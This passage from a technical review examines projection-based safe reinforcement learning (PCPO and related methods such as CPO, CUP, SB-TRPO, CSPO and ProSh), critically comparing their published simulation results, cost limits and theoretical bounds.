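| CCPO | 4.9 / 23.7 | 0.5 / 28.6 | 0.3 / 25.1 | 4.5 / 13.9 |
| CPO | 50.2 / 22.4 | 46.9 / 12.7 | 4.8 / 25.7 | 26.1 / 17.7 |
| CUP | 41.1 / 21.0 | 16.5 / −1.4 | 2.1 / 17.5 | 15.2 / 4.0 |
| PCRPO | 42.8 / 22.0 | 11.9 / 24.9 | 16.8 / 8.8 | 6.6 / 15.2 |
| FRI | 4.8 / 18.1 | 6.6 / 30.7 | 8.3 / 10.1 | 83.6 / 25.9 |

CCPO had the fewest violations on three tasks and almost the fewest on PointGoal, usually with a competitive return. On RacecarGoal, its safety came with a lower reward. This measure probably favours CCPO over CPO and CUP, which limit only the average cost. Hao and colleagues did not test PCPO, so these results do not show whether projecting gradients works better than projecting policies onto a safe set.

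## What the developers' own simulations found

The bounds in the proofs are too loose to predict how PCPO behaves in practice, so the case for it depends on experiments. Yang and colleagues published the first of these in 2020. They tested PCPO in simulation on Circle and Gather, two tasks by CPO's developers, and on two road-traffic problems.

In Gather, the agent earns 10 for each green apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each red one. Circle and Gather each had one version with a point mass and another with the four-legged robot, known as the ant. In Grid, the agent switches the traffic lights in a network of streets and earns reward for fast-moving traffic. In Bottleneck, the agent adjusts the top speeds of self-driving cars to get as many vehicles as possible through merging lanes.

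| Task | What costs 1 | Limit $h$ per run | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | a step outside the strip | 5 | 50 |
| Ant Circle | a step outside the strip | 10 | 500 |
| Point Gather | a red apple | 0.1 | 15 |
| Ant Gather | a red apple | 0.2 | 500 |
| Grid | a step with a light red for over 7 seconds | 0 | 400 |
| Bottleneck | a step with a human driver below 5 m/s for over 10 seconds | 0 | 500 |

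The limit of 0.1 in point Gather allows one red apple in ten runs. The limit of zero in Grid allows no long red lights. No policy of the type used here can meet that limit exactly, because it draws its actions from a normal distribution and always has some chance of leaving a light red too long. PCPO therefore never starts an update in Grid from a policy that meets the limit, so Theorem 3.1 never applies there.

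Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with CPO, TRPO, and two multiplier methods, one that learns its weight and one that keeps it fixed. TRPO ignores cost, so its results indicate how much reward is available without a limit. They ran each method five times per task with $\delta = 10^{-4}$. The multiplier methods appear only in the point-mass results, so CPO is the only other method with a cost limit on the ant and traffic tasks.

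### Fewer violations than CPO

Yang and colleagues report that PCPO averaged over 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. They do not show how they calculated these averages, and the first cannot be a plain average of their single-task ratios. At equal reward, PCPO had 66 times fewer violations than CPO in point Circle and 15 times fewer in point Gather. With six tasks, the point Circle ratio alone would bring a plain average to 11.

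These two ratios compare the total cost each method incurred in training before reaching a given reward. A method can therefore do well either by keeping its policies safe or by learning quickly. The cost of a run of point Circle is at most 50. If PCPO's runs had each incurred a cost of about 5, the permitted amount, CPO's could have incurred at most ten times as much, so CPO would have needed over six times as many updates to reach a ratio of 66. If CPO did not need that many, PCPO must have stayed well below its limit.

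PCPO's advantage over CPO was smaller in the traffic tasks. It had about 6.7 times fewer violations in Grid (85.15% fewer) and 5.42 times fewer in Bottleneck. It also broke the limit slightly more in the traffic tasks than in the point-mass tasks, which Yang and colleagues attribute to more complex behaviour and a non-convex constraint set.

The developers also write that only PCPO learned policies within the limit on every task. This can be true only if we choose the better projection for each task, because the KL version violated the limit more than TRPO did in Grid.

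The learned multiplier lagged, as it had in CPO's tests. Its cost fluctuated in point Circle, and it gave up too much reward. The fixed weight came close to the cost limit with slightly more reward, but finding a good value took a lot of work.

These tests are stricter than the theory requires because the plots show undiscounted cost, while the theorems limit discounted cost. An ant that incurs a cost of 1 at each of its 500 steps has an undiscounted cost of 500 but a discounted cost of only about 184.

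### How the settings affect the comparison

Giving every method the same small step size $\delta$ puts CPO at a disadvantage, because it slows CPO's recovery from a violation but not PCPO's. At $\delta = 10^{-4}$, CPO needs about ten times as many recovery steps as at 0.01, the value Achiam and colleagues used in Circle.

This probably matters most in point Circle and point Gather, the tasks with the two largest ratios. In the later SPACE experiments, training in both tasks began above the cost limit. Those experiments used the same limit as the 2020 runs for point Circle and a looser one for point Gather, so the 2020 runs probably started above their limits too. The ant tasks started below their limits, and Yang and colleagues give no ratios for them.

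This explanation fits a further test in which Yang and colleagues set the limit to zero and shrank the safe area. PCPO still beat CPO on both reward and cost, and CPO needed more recovery steps. Comparing the two methods at several step sizes would show how much of the gap comes from the projection itself. A larger $\delta$ would make the linear estimates less accurate, so PCPO's developers had a reason to keep it small.

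The two methods also differ in that only CPO uses a line search. Yang and colleagues ran CPO with and without it at $\delta = 0.01$. Without the search, CPO met the limit slightly faster, but its reward varied more, especially in point Circle. Part of PCPO's speed may come from having no line search. Yang and colleagues suspect that the search matters less at smaller step sizes, but they did not test this.

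PCPO's developers also left out the safety margin that Achiam and colleagues had added to the cost in most of their CPO experiments. This put the two methods on equal terms, but it means that PCPO beat a simpler version of CPO than the one Achiam and colleagues had mainly used.

The networks were small, with two hidden layers and fewer than 10,000 parameters. Five runs per task is also a small sample for estimating how often training goes badly wrong. The results are reasonable evidence that PCPO recovers faster than CPO at this step size, but weaker evidence about other settings.

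### L2 or KL projection

The L2 projection generally kept cost lower than the KL projection, but its reward tended to fluctuate in point Circle, ant Circle and ant Gather. Reward rose more steadily with the KL projection in every task.

L2 projection led to less total cost during training than KL projection in the ant and traffic tasks, but not in the two point-mass tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to poor estimates of the Fisher matrix in larger problems, which distort the KL projection but not the L2 one.

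The L2 projection had a higher reward than the KL projection in ant Circle after about 2,250 updates, but a lower one in point Gather. Under the tightened limits, only the KL version both satisfied the constraint and had the highest reward. With the L2 version, the cost varied widely in point Circle, and training settled on a policy with poor reward in point Gather. Yang and colleagues explain that the L2 cost correction undid the progress made by the reward step, as in the previous section's counterexample.

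### SPACE and its baseline policies

The SPACE experiments of 2021 tested whether a baseline policy could speed up learning even if it was unsafe or earned little reward. Yang and colleagues used the same four tasks and added a car-racing game. They changed some settings, such as lowering the limit in ant Circle from 10 to 5, so the numbers in the two papers are not directly comparable.

In the racing game, the agent sees only the pixels on the screen. It earns reward for each new piece of track it covers, loses some at every time step, and may brake at most five times. Yang and colleagues trained a network as the baseline policy, using a recording of 20 minutes of play by a person who was told to stay in the lane but did not know about the braking limit. It earned a reward of only about 5, while SPACE and PCPO both reached 40 during training.

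For the other tasks, the developers used a safe reinforcement learning algorithm to train three kinds of baseline policy: one with almost no cost, one that exceeded the cost limit, and one with a cost close to the limit. None was guaranteed to earn the best possible reward.

SPACE keeps the policy within a set distance of the baseline policy, and this distance starts small. Whenever cost has risen or reward has fallen since the previous update, SPACE increases the distance by ten times the squared difference between the current cost and the cost limit. A bad baseline policy can therefore guide early learning without holding the agent back later.

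The comparison methods were CPO and PCPO with the same guidance, plus PCPO without any. Yang and colleagues added the distance from the baseline policy to the reward objective, with either a fixed weight or one that was supposed to fade. The published fading rule is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = (\lambda_k)^\beta, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

This rule does not make the weight fade to zero. A weight of 1, the reported value, stays at 1, and any other positive weight moves towards 1. The fixed and fading versions behaved differently in the experiments, so the program probably used another rule.

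### What guidance added

Yang and colleagues report that SPACE had 10 times fewer violations and 40% more reward on average than the other methods, though its margins over the strongest of them were smaller. In the racing game, SPACE had 3 times fewer violations than unguided PCPO, its closest competitor, by the time both reached a reward of 40. It earned at least 10% more reward than the best alternative in Bottleneck and the racing game, but in Grid it ended with less reward than methods that broke the limit.

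These results come from the three tasks that the main paper presents as the most challenging. According to the supplement, CPO and PCPO with fading guidance did about as well as SPACE or slightly better on the point-mass and ant tasks, so SPACE's extra projection seems to help only on some tasks. Yang and colleagues also tried both projections on each task and reported the better one, which makes SPACE look somewhat better than it would to a user who had to choose one in advance.

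The violation counts also leave out any violations that occurred in obtaining the baseline policy. In Bottleneck, PCPO training produced that policy. SPACE then reached a higher reward than PCPO and met the limit sooner, but it started with everything PCPO had learned. The comparison is fair if someone already has such a policy. Otherwise, the violations from the earlier training should count too.

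The best kind of baseline policy depended on whether training started above or below the cost limit. In the point-mass tasks, which started above it, a cautious baseline helped SPACE reach safety quickly. In ant Gather, which started below it, a baseline with high reward and high cost led to faster progress at around the 200th update. The final reward in both ant tasks was the same with either baseline, because SPACE had moved away from the baseline by then.

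Yang and colleagues also ran SPACE with a fixed distance. In ant Circle, the robot received 2.3 times as much reward with the growing distance as with the fixed one, which held it close to a poor baseline policy. In point Gather, the reward was the same with both. The starting distance had little effect on average performance, but in the racing game the standard deviation of reward was six times larger with a starting distance of 1 than with 25. Yang and colleagues suggest that when the policy is far outside a small region, the linear estimates become inaccurate and the projection makes the policy zigzag.

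Violations still occurred during training with SPACE, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Even an agent that never exceeds its limit can accumulate a lot of cost. Training in ant Circle took 2,500 updates of 200 runs each, so a robot with an average cost of 5 per run would spend 2.5 million steps outside the strip. This is harmless in simulation but would be a serious problem if each step outside could damage a real robot.

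### Limits written in plain English

In all these tasks, a programmer had to write the cost as a formula. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) used PCPO in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* to train agents that receive their limits as English sentences. Three of the five researchers had also worked on PCPO, so this was not an independent test.

The developers built a set of tasks called HazardWorld. In its grid version, the agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a 13-by-13 grid while avoiding lava, water or grass. Crowd workers wrote 984 constraints for this version and another 2,381 for a version with a simulated robot. Some limit how many times the agent may enter dangerous squares, and some set a minimum distance from them. Others depend on what the agent has already done, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

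The agent, called POLCO, has two networks. The first reads the sentence, marks the forbidden squares in view, and predicts how many violations the sentence allows. The second uses these predictions to choose actions. Yang and colleagues trained it using PCPO with the KL projection, which they chose because it worked better here than L2. They also set the discount factor for cost to 1, which makes the cost bound in Theorem 3.1 infinite.

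PCPO in this system keeps the *predicted* cost below the *predicted* limit. If the first network's predictions miss a lava square, the projection does not keep the agent away from it. To make the predictions reliable, Yang and colleagues trained the first network before the second, using the true violations from 5,000 runs of an agent that moved at random. Each run lasted up to 200 steps, so the training data covered up to a million steps, including some that violated the constraints.

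For the final test, Yang and colleagues changed the rewards and used sentences the agent had never seen. In the grid version, the key was now worth −3 points instead of 3. The agent could adapt its policy to the new rewards but received no signal about true costs. POLCO earned up to 11 times as much reward as the comparison methods, with up to 1.8 times fewer violations. These figures are the best cases and have no error bars. The factor of 11 may also partly reflect a very low reward for the comparison method, since the main comparison method mostly failed to learn the new task.

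That main comparison method also used PCPO, but with a single network that took the sentence and the map view together, so the gap between the two methods measures the benefit of interpreting the sentence separately and isn't evidence for projection. For the robot version, Yang and colleagues even used CPO to adapt the policy to its new task.

The learning curves from the first stage of training are more informative about PCPO. Yang and colleagues compared it there with TRPO and a fixed multiplier. PCPO improved reward while staying within the limit, TRPO exceeded the limit by a wide margin, and the fixed multiplier was too cautious to gain much reward. They did not include CPO or a learned multiplier here, so we can't tell whether another constrained method would have trained POLCO equally well.

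*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) addressed the same problem with a multiplier method instead of PCPO. It also replaced the true costs with predictions from text. The resulting policies were safer but sometimes too conservative, because the predictor misclassified risky but permitted actions as violations.

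## Later methods and comparisons by other groups

PCPO's developers found that it achieved higher reward and fewer constraint violations than CPO. Other groups have since run PCPO on different tasks as a baseline for their own new methods. PCPO did not clearly outperform CPO in any of the three such comparisons described here.

### CUP's tests of 2022

CUP also improves the policy and then projects it, but it optimises the surrogates directly by gradient descent and enforces the cost limit in the projection with a multiplier. Yang and colleagues, who developed CUP, compared it with CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS on five simulated robot tasks, running each method ten times. FOCOPS solves almost the same problem as CPO for the action probabilities and then fits the network to the solution. The table lists the average reward, then the average cost, over the last 500 iterations.

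| Task (cost limit) | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103) | 1030 / 120.8 | 91 / 174.8 | 1663 / 101.3 | 1744 / 99.1 |
| Hopper (83) | 876 / 76.6 | 215 / 36.6 | 1688 / 102.3 | 2026 / 80.0 |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 18.8 / 42.1 | 37.7 / 74.4 | 28.2 / 26.5 | 33.4 / 23.3 |
| Humanoid (20) | 327 / 26.1 | 962 / 48.7 | 543 / 20.0 | 1067 / 19.9 |
| Humanoid-Circle (50) | 238 / 43.6 | 525 / 50.8 | 713 / 47.7 | 769 / 48.2 |

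PCPO's average cost exceeded the limit in four of the five tasks. In Humanoid-Circle the excess was 0.8, small next to the reported spread of 4.6. The cost was three times the limit in Swimmer and more than twice the limit in Humanoid. PCPO met the limit in Hopper, where it earned about a tenth of CUP's reward.

PCPO earned two to three times CPO's reward in Swimmer and both Humanoid tasks, but at a higher cost each time. In Ant, it had the lowest reward and the highest cost of all the methods tested, so a different balance between reward and safety cannot fully explain its poor result there.

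CUP stayed within the limit on every task, but this is weak evidence for projection itself. CUP's multiplier grows in proportion to the current violation, as in an ordinary multiplier method, so the projection can lag behind the policy in the same way. Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the cost after one update, but it grows with the number of states whenever the advantage estimates mix recorded costs with a critic's predictions. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so the bound does not explain CUP's results.

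### When the limit is zero

CPO's trust region has the same shape whether the policy is far below its limit or almost on it. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf changed this with C-TRPO in 2025. As Belouadah and colleagues describe the method, it adds a second term to the divergence that defines the trust region:

$$\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) + \beta\, \bar{D}_\phi(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The new term $\bar{D}_\phi$ uses the cost advantage to estimate how much a new policy would change the expected cost. It acts as a barrier that grows steeply as the policy approaches the cost limit, and the weight $\beta$ sets its strength. C-TRPO needs no separate cost condition because the trust region is supposed to contain only safe policies.

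Near a safe policy, for example, a logarithmic barrier amounts to replacing $H$ with $H + \beta\, a a^T / b^2$, which flattens the ellipsoid in the direction of the cost gradient. One update can then change the predicted cost by at most $|b|\sqrt{2\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$, that is 14% of the remaining slack, so the steps toward the limit get smaller as the policy nears it.

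In the worked example with $b = -0.5$ and $\delta = 0.5$, setting $\beta = 1$ would move the policy to about $(0.27,\, 0.15)$. The reward surrogate would rise by 0.44, and the policy would stay 0.08 below its limit. PCPO's KL projection raised the surrogate slightly more, by 0.47, but left the policy exactly at its limit.

If the current policy is unsafe, C-TRPO switches to a recovery step that only lowers cost, as CPO does. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that these recovery steps cause problems when the cost limit is zero, as in tasks where any cost means a serious failure, such as a collision with a person. A stochastic policy nearly always has some expected cost, so under a zero limit it is in recovery almost permanently.

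In their two-decision example, the agent first chooses whether to enter a second state, where one action earns a reward and another may incur a cost. The best policy enters and takes the rewarding action. But if the agent starts out taking the costly action some of the time, it can also lower its cost by entering less often. With CPO's recovery step, the probability of entering can never rise above its starting value, so the agent may end up perfectly safe but miss most of the reward.

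SB-TRPO asks for only part of the cost reduction that a recovery step could achieve. Let $\Delta_r$ be the ordinary TRPO step for reward and $\Delta_c$ the recovery step. The update is a mixture of the two,

$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c,$$

with the smallest $\mu$ for which predicted cost falls by a set fraction of what $\Delta_c$ would achieve. Wagner and colleagues used a fraction of three quarters. Both steps lie within the trust region, so every mixture of them does too.

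In the worked example with $b = 2$, this gives $\mu = 0.87$. Predicted cost falls by 0.84 and the reward surrogate by 0.73, compared with 1.12 and 0.98 for the full recovery step. The mixture saves little reward here because the reward and cost gradients point in almost the same direction. If they were orthogonal under the $H^{-1}$ inner product, the reward surrogate would rise by a quarter of the gain from a full TRPO step.

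For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the update reaches the lowest possible cost and, among policies with that cost, the highest reward. This version uses the true reward and cost of every candidate policy, which no program can compute for a robot.

They tested the practical version on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of zero. Each method had five runs of 20 million steps. The rival methods came from SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and used its default settings. The table again shows reward, then cost.

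| Task | CPO | PCPO | CUP | C-TRPO | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.96 / 0.98 | 12 / 4.4 | 9.6 / 48 | 0.56 / 3.9 | 7.5 / 0.28 |
| Point Push | −1.6 / 5.8 | −1.4 / 14 | 0.18 / 25 | −1.7 / 7.8 | 0.43 / 8.0 |
| Car Push | −1.4 / 4.2 | −0.58 / 17 | −0.03 / 85 | −1.3 / 8.9 | 0.53 / 14 |
| Point Goal | −1.5 / 9.3 | −1.6 / 18 | 7.2 / 110 | −2.5 / 8.7 | 2.4 / 18 |
| Car Goal | −0.89 / 13 | −0.95 / 17 | 6.1 / 110 | −2.1 / 8.5 | 2.1 / 18 |
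| Hopper | 880 / 0.00 | 750 / 3.9 | 1400 / 0.43 | 4.2 / 0.00 | 860 / 0.00 |
| Swimmer | −3.8 / 0.02 | −8.2 / 73 | 38 / 0.14 | −18 / 0.06 | 49 / 0.87 |

PCPO had a higher average cost than CPO on all seven tasks. Its reward was substantially higher only in Car Circle, where it was about twelve times CPO's. In Swimmer, PCPO again did badly on both reward and cost.

Unlike CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO, SB-TRPO earned a positive reward on every task. However, it did not meet the strict safety standard that motivated it. In the two Goal tasks, about a third of its episodes had a violation, and its average cost was about twice that of C-TRPO.

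Wagner and colleagues also checked their explanation for CPO's low reward by measuring the angle between each update and the reward gradient. In Car Circle, most updates by CPO and C-TRPO were at about 90° or more, so they either didn't improve reward or reduced it. Most updates by SB-TRPO were at 60° to 70°. This is good evidence that recovery steps were limiting the reward of CPO and C-TRPO in that task.

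The test provides little evidence about C-TRPO's barrier, because a limit of zero leaves no margin for the barrier to maintain. When the researchers raised the limit to 15, the rival methods became less safe on the easier tasks without gaining much reward. On the harder tasks, their reward rose modestly.

### Correcting in proportion to the slope

CSPO, the 2026 method of Belouadah and colleagues, is a multiplier method that borrows the geometry of the L2 projection. While the policy breaks its limit, CSPO raises the weight on cost from $\lambda$ to

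$$\lambda + \alpha\,\frac{b}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction $b/\lVert a\rVert^2$ is the multiple of the cost gradient that an L2 projection would subtract to correct the violation $b$. CSPO includes a share $\alpha$ of that correction in its update. Like the projection's multiple, the extra weight is larger where cost changes slowly with the parameters, and it appears as soon as the policy crosses the limit, while $\lambda$ is still adjusting.

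CSPO corrects constraint violations with many small gradient steps, rather than the single step PCPO uses, and stops when the KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold. A large violation should therefore not move the policy far outside the trust region.

The published pseudocode, however, calculates the length of the cost gradient, $\lVert a\rVert$, without the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the formula for the cost. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this makes $1/\lVert a\rVert^2$ too large by a factor of 10,000. The program then caps this value, so the cap may sometimes determine the size of the correction more than the gradient does.

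Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs of ten million steps each. They ran the other methods in OmniSafe. The table gives reward and cost for four of the tasks, averaged over the middle half of the results from the last 100 epochs.

| Task | CPO | PCPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3056 / 19.6 | 1729 / 18.5 | 3043 / 18.0 | 3232 / 24.5 |
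| Humanoid | 6213 / 18.3 | 4706 / 14.7 | 5451 / 15.9 | 6497 / 18.0 |
| Hopper | 1639 / 28.1 | 1113 / 22.5 | 1597 / 23.2 | 1692 / 7.1 |
| PointGoal | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.8 / 27.1 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

Here PCPO's reward was between 12% and 43% lower than CPO's. PCPO met the limit on three of the four tasks and exceeded it on PointGoal by about as much as CPO did.

C-TRPO did much better with a positive limit than with a limit of zero. Its average cost was within the limit on six of the nine tasks but exceeded it on the other three, reaching 34.8 in CarButton. A trust region designed to contain only safe policies therefore does not guarantee safety in practice, where the algorithm has to estimate the region's shape from samples.

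CSPO stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks, but it did not always earn the most reward. In HalfCheetah, C-TRPO earned 37% more at almost the same cost. Belouadah and colleagues also set CSPO's $\alpha$ to 0.85 for the running tasks and 0.3 for the navigation tasks, while the other methods kept the same settings throughout. A version of CSPO that adjusts $\alpha$ automatically controlled cost about as well.

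They measured how long several methods took to get back within the limit after breaking it. CUP took longer than CSPO on every task. Its average ranged from 6 to 38 epochs across tasks, compared with 2 to 8 for CSPO. We would expect this if CUP's multiplier lags. They did not measure PCPO, so their results do not test the claim that it recovers quickly.

### Learning from old runs

PCPO, CPO and CUP discard their recorded runs after each update. Off-policy methods keep old runs and learn from them many times, so they usually need fewer new ones. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) introduced an off-policy method that corrects individual actions during training, an idea close to projection.

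When a critic predicts that the policy's action would push cost above the limit, SGPC generates a few dozen random changes to that action, or fewer on simpler tasks. It picks the change with the lowest sum of two penalties, one for the size of the change and one for the predicted cost above the limit. Training then pulls the policy towards the corrected action. The researchers considered an exact projection onto the actions predicted to be safe, but this may have no solution and takes a lot of computation. The agent never executes the corrected action, so SGPC does not protect it while it collects data.

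A separate multiplier controls the strength of this pull. It grows while SGPC keeps finding better actions and otherwise stays constant. An ordinary multiplier falls once the policy is safe, which lets the reward term push the policy back over the limit, but SGPC's second multiplier still applies when that happens.

Liu and colleagues compared two versions of SGPC with CPO and CUP on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25. They trained each method five times and tested it in 500 episodes. CPO's average cost exceeded the limit on six tasks and CUP's on two, while both versions of SGPC kept their average cost within the limit on all eight. In PointGoal, one version of SGPC achieved a reward of 25.6, compared with 7.1 for CPO and 9.9 for CUP.

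Training lasted only one million steps on four of the tasks and three million on the others. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CPO and CUP were still improving on several tasks and may have needed more. The OmniSafe results support this, since CPO earned 22.6 in PointGoal after ten million steps, although a different implementation may account for some of the difference. SGPC therefore seems to learn from less data, but the comparison doesn't show that it would still be ahead after longer training. Liu and colleagues did not test PCPO.

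### Why PCPO did worse than in its own paper

Like PCPO, CUP had worse results in other groups' tests than in its developers' own. Its developers reported average costs within the limit on all five of their tasks. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, CUP exceeded a limit of 25 in Ant (26.6) and PointButton (30.1). Liu and colleagues measured a cost of 119 for CUP in Walker2d. Developers know their own method best and choose the tasks and settings, which probably explains some of the gap between PCPO's original results and the later ones.

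In the CUP paper, Yang and colleagues blame the linear and quadratic approximations in CPO and PCPO, and suggest that the errors are worse for complex robots. They did not test this by changing only the approximations. As partial support, they mention that the initial policies of CPO and PCPO were not guaranteed to meet the limit in two navigation tasks. If they mean the policies before the first update, the approximations cannot be responsible, because neither method had used them yet.

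The approximations also can't be the whole explanation, because CPO makes the same ones and still earned 95% of CSPO's reward in Ant in the OmniSafe tests, while PCPO earned only 53%. But PCPO relies on the approximations more than CPO does, because repairing a violation can move its policy outside the trust region. This could explain PCPO's high costs in Swimmer and Humanoid in CUP's table, but nobody has checked.

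Larger networks are also unlikely to be a cause. Wagner and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 units and observations of at most 88 numbers. Their networks for wheeled robots have about 10,000 parameters, roughly as many as the largest networks in PCPO's original tests.

The step size is a more likely explanation. PCPO's developers used $\delta = 10^{-4}$ for every method, while Belouadah and colleagues used 0.01 for CPO and PCPO. The larger value makes each reward step about ten times as long and the error of a linear estimate about a hundred times as large. It probably also removes much of the disadvantage that CPO had with the smaller value in the original tests.

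OmniSafe adds a line search, which Belouadah and colleagues allowed up to 15 attempts. This search can also remove PCPO's fast recovery, so their results don't show how quickly the original algorithm would have recovered. But the search is a less convincing explanation for the low reward in Ant, where PCPO's cost was already well below the limit at the end of training.

OmniSafe's violation $b$ may also be on the wrong scale. OmniSafe computes it from an episode's total undiscounted cost, while the cost gradient is for discounted cost. For a steady cost over 1,000 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, the undiscounted total is ten times the discounted one. After a violation, the projection would therefore overcorrect and reduce reward. For a safe policy, the program would overestimate the slack and start correcting too late.

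PCPO's low reward may result from the geometry of its update, which moves less far along the cost limit than CPO's does. The difference is largest when the reward and cost gradients point in nearly the same direction. This is likely in the running tasks, where speed earns reward but too much speed incurs a cost. PCPO's reward was 24% to 43% below CPO's in the three running tasks in the table, and 12% below in PointGoal. These results are consistent with the geometric explanation, but four tasks are too few to confirm it.

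Poor estimates of the Fisher matrix are the only cause with some direct evidence. That evidence comes from the traffic-light task, where PCPO's developers needed twenty conjugate gradient iterations instead of ten. Belouadah and colleagues used fifteen, with a damping coefficient of 0.1. Damping adds this coefficient to every eigenvalue of $H$, which makes the computation more stable but changes the projection. For a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.001, the inverse falls from 1,000 to about 10. The KL projection's main advantage over the L2 projection is that it can use parameters that barely affect behaviour, and this damping makes it much less able to use them.

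To separate these explanations, one could run PCPO on the tasks where it did badly, with and without the line search and at several step sizes, and record the difference between the actual and predicted cost after each update. None of the later comparisons included this test.

### Shields instead of small steps

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) objects that trust-region methods give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. This objection does not depend on how PCPO performs in experiments, and the loose cost bound in PCPO's own theorem supports it.

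Their alternative, ProSh, is a shield, a mechanism that overrides dangerous choices before the agent acts on them. A traditional shield blocks every action that could be unsafe, which is too strict when the limit applies to average cost. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a risky action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe action with neither. A traditional shield would always block the risky action, but with a limit of 0.5, the best permitted policy takes it half the time.

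ProSh instead gives the agent a budget for future cost, which starts at the limit and changes during the run. A backup critic $Q_b(s,a)$ estimates the lowest future cost still achievable after action $a$ in state $s$. The agent proposes a probability and a budget for each action, and the shield raises any budget below the critic's estimate. If the average of these budgets exceeds the agent's remaining budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the average down to the remaining budget.

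In the example, suppose the agent proposes the risky action 90% of the time. This would require an average budget of 0.9, but the agent has only 0.5. The shield therefore replaces the proposal with the safe action 44% of the time, since $0.9 \times (1 - 0.444) = 0.5$. The agent then takes the risky action half the time, which is the best it can do within the limit.

The guarantee depends on the largest error of the backup critic, $\Delta_b$. If the starting budget is $h$, and the critic estimates that some policy can keep cost within it, the shielded policy satisfies

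$$J_C(\pi) \le h + \frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma}.$$

This bound applies throughout training and doesn't depend on the step size, because the shield checks the agent's choices in each state the agent reaches. It contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, whereas PCPO's bound contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

But the bound is useful only if the critic is very accurate. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 allows an excess cost of 20. Limiting the excess to 1 would require errors of at most 0.005, even though the critic's values can reach 100 if each step costs up to 1. $\Delta_b$ is also the largest error over all states and actions, including those the agent has never tried. PCPO's bound has the same weakness.

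Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give several conditions under which the critic's error shrinks to zero. In problems with finitely many states and actions, for example, it does so if the agent explores enough, but this includes trying the dangerous actions that a shield should prevent. Their results for neural networks require very large networks whose parameters stay close to their starting values. At the start of training, when the critic has learned nothing, the guarantee may put no limit on the cost.

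The underestimation that Gao and colleagues found in cost critics would be particularly harmful here, because the shield uses its critic to detect danger. ProSh reduces the problem by training two critics and using a weighted mix of their lower prediction and their average. If the critics predict 8 and 12, equal weights give 9, which is better than 8 but still below the average of 10, so some bias may remain.

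The shield also needs a safe backup policy. ProSh learns its backup policy during training, alongside the main one, so early on the action that looks safest may not be safe. A designer who already has a reliable controller could use that instead. Without one, a shielded method relies on good cost estimates rather than on small updates.

The experiments suggest that ProSh can work even though the bound is loose. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with cost limits of 10 or 5, running each method three times and using OmniSafe's settings for the other methods. They report that ProSh stayed within the limit throughout training in HalfCheetah and Hopper, and after a few steps in the two Circle tasks, while CPO exceeded the limit in all four. In the two Goal tasks, ProSh's average cost was below the limit, but part of the spread around that average was above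 it, and CPO earned more reward. The comparison did not include PCPO or CUP, and three runs per method could easily have missed rare failures.

All of these experiments were in simulation, and none trained a language model. Wagner and colleagues assume training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no harm. No method they tested was close to perfectly safe on the harder tasks, so they recommend further safeguards once the trained policy is in use.
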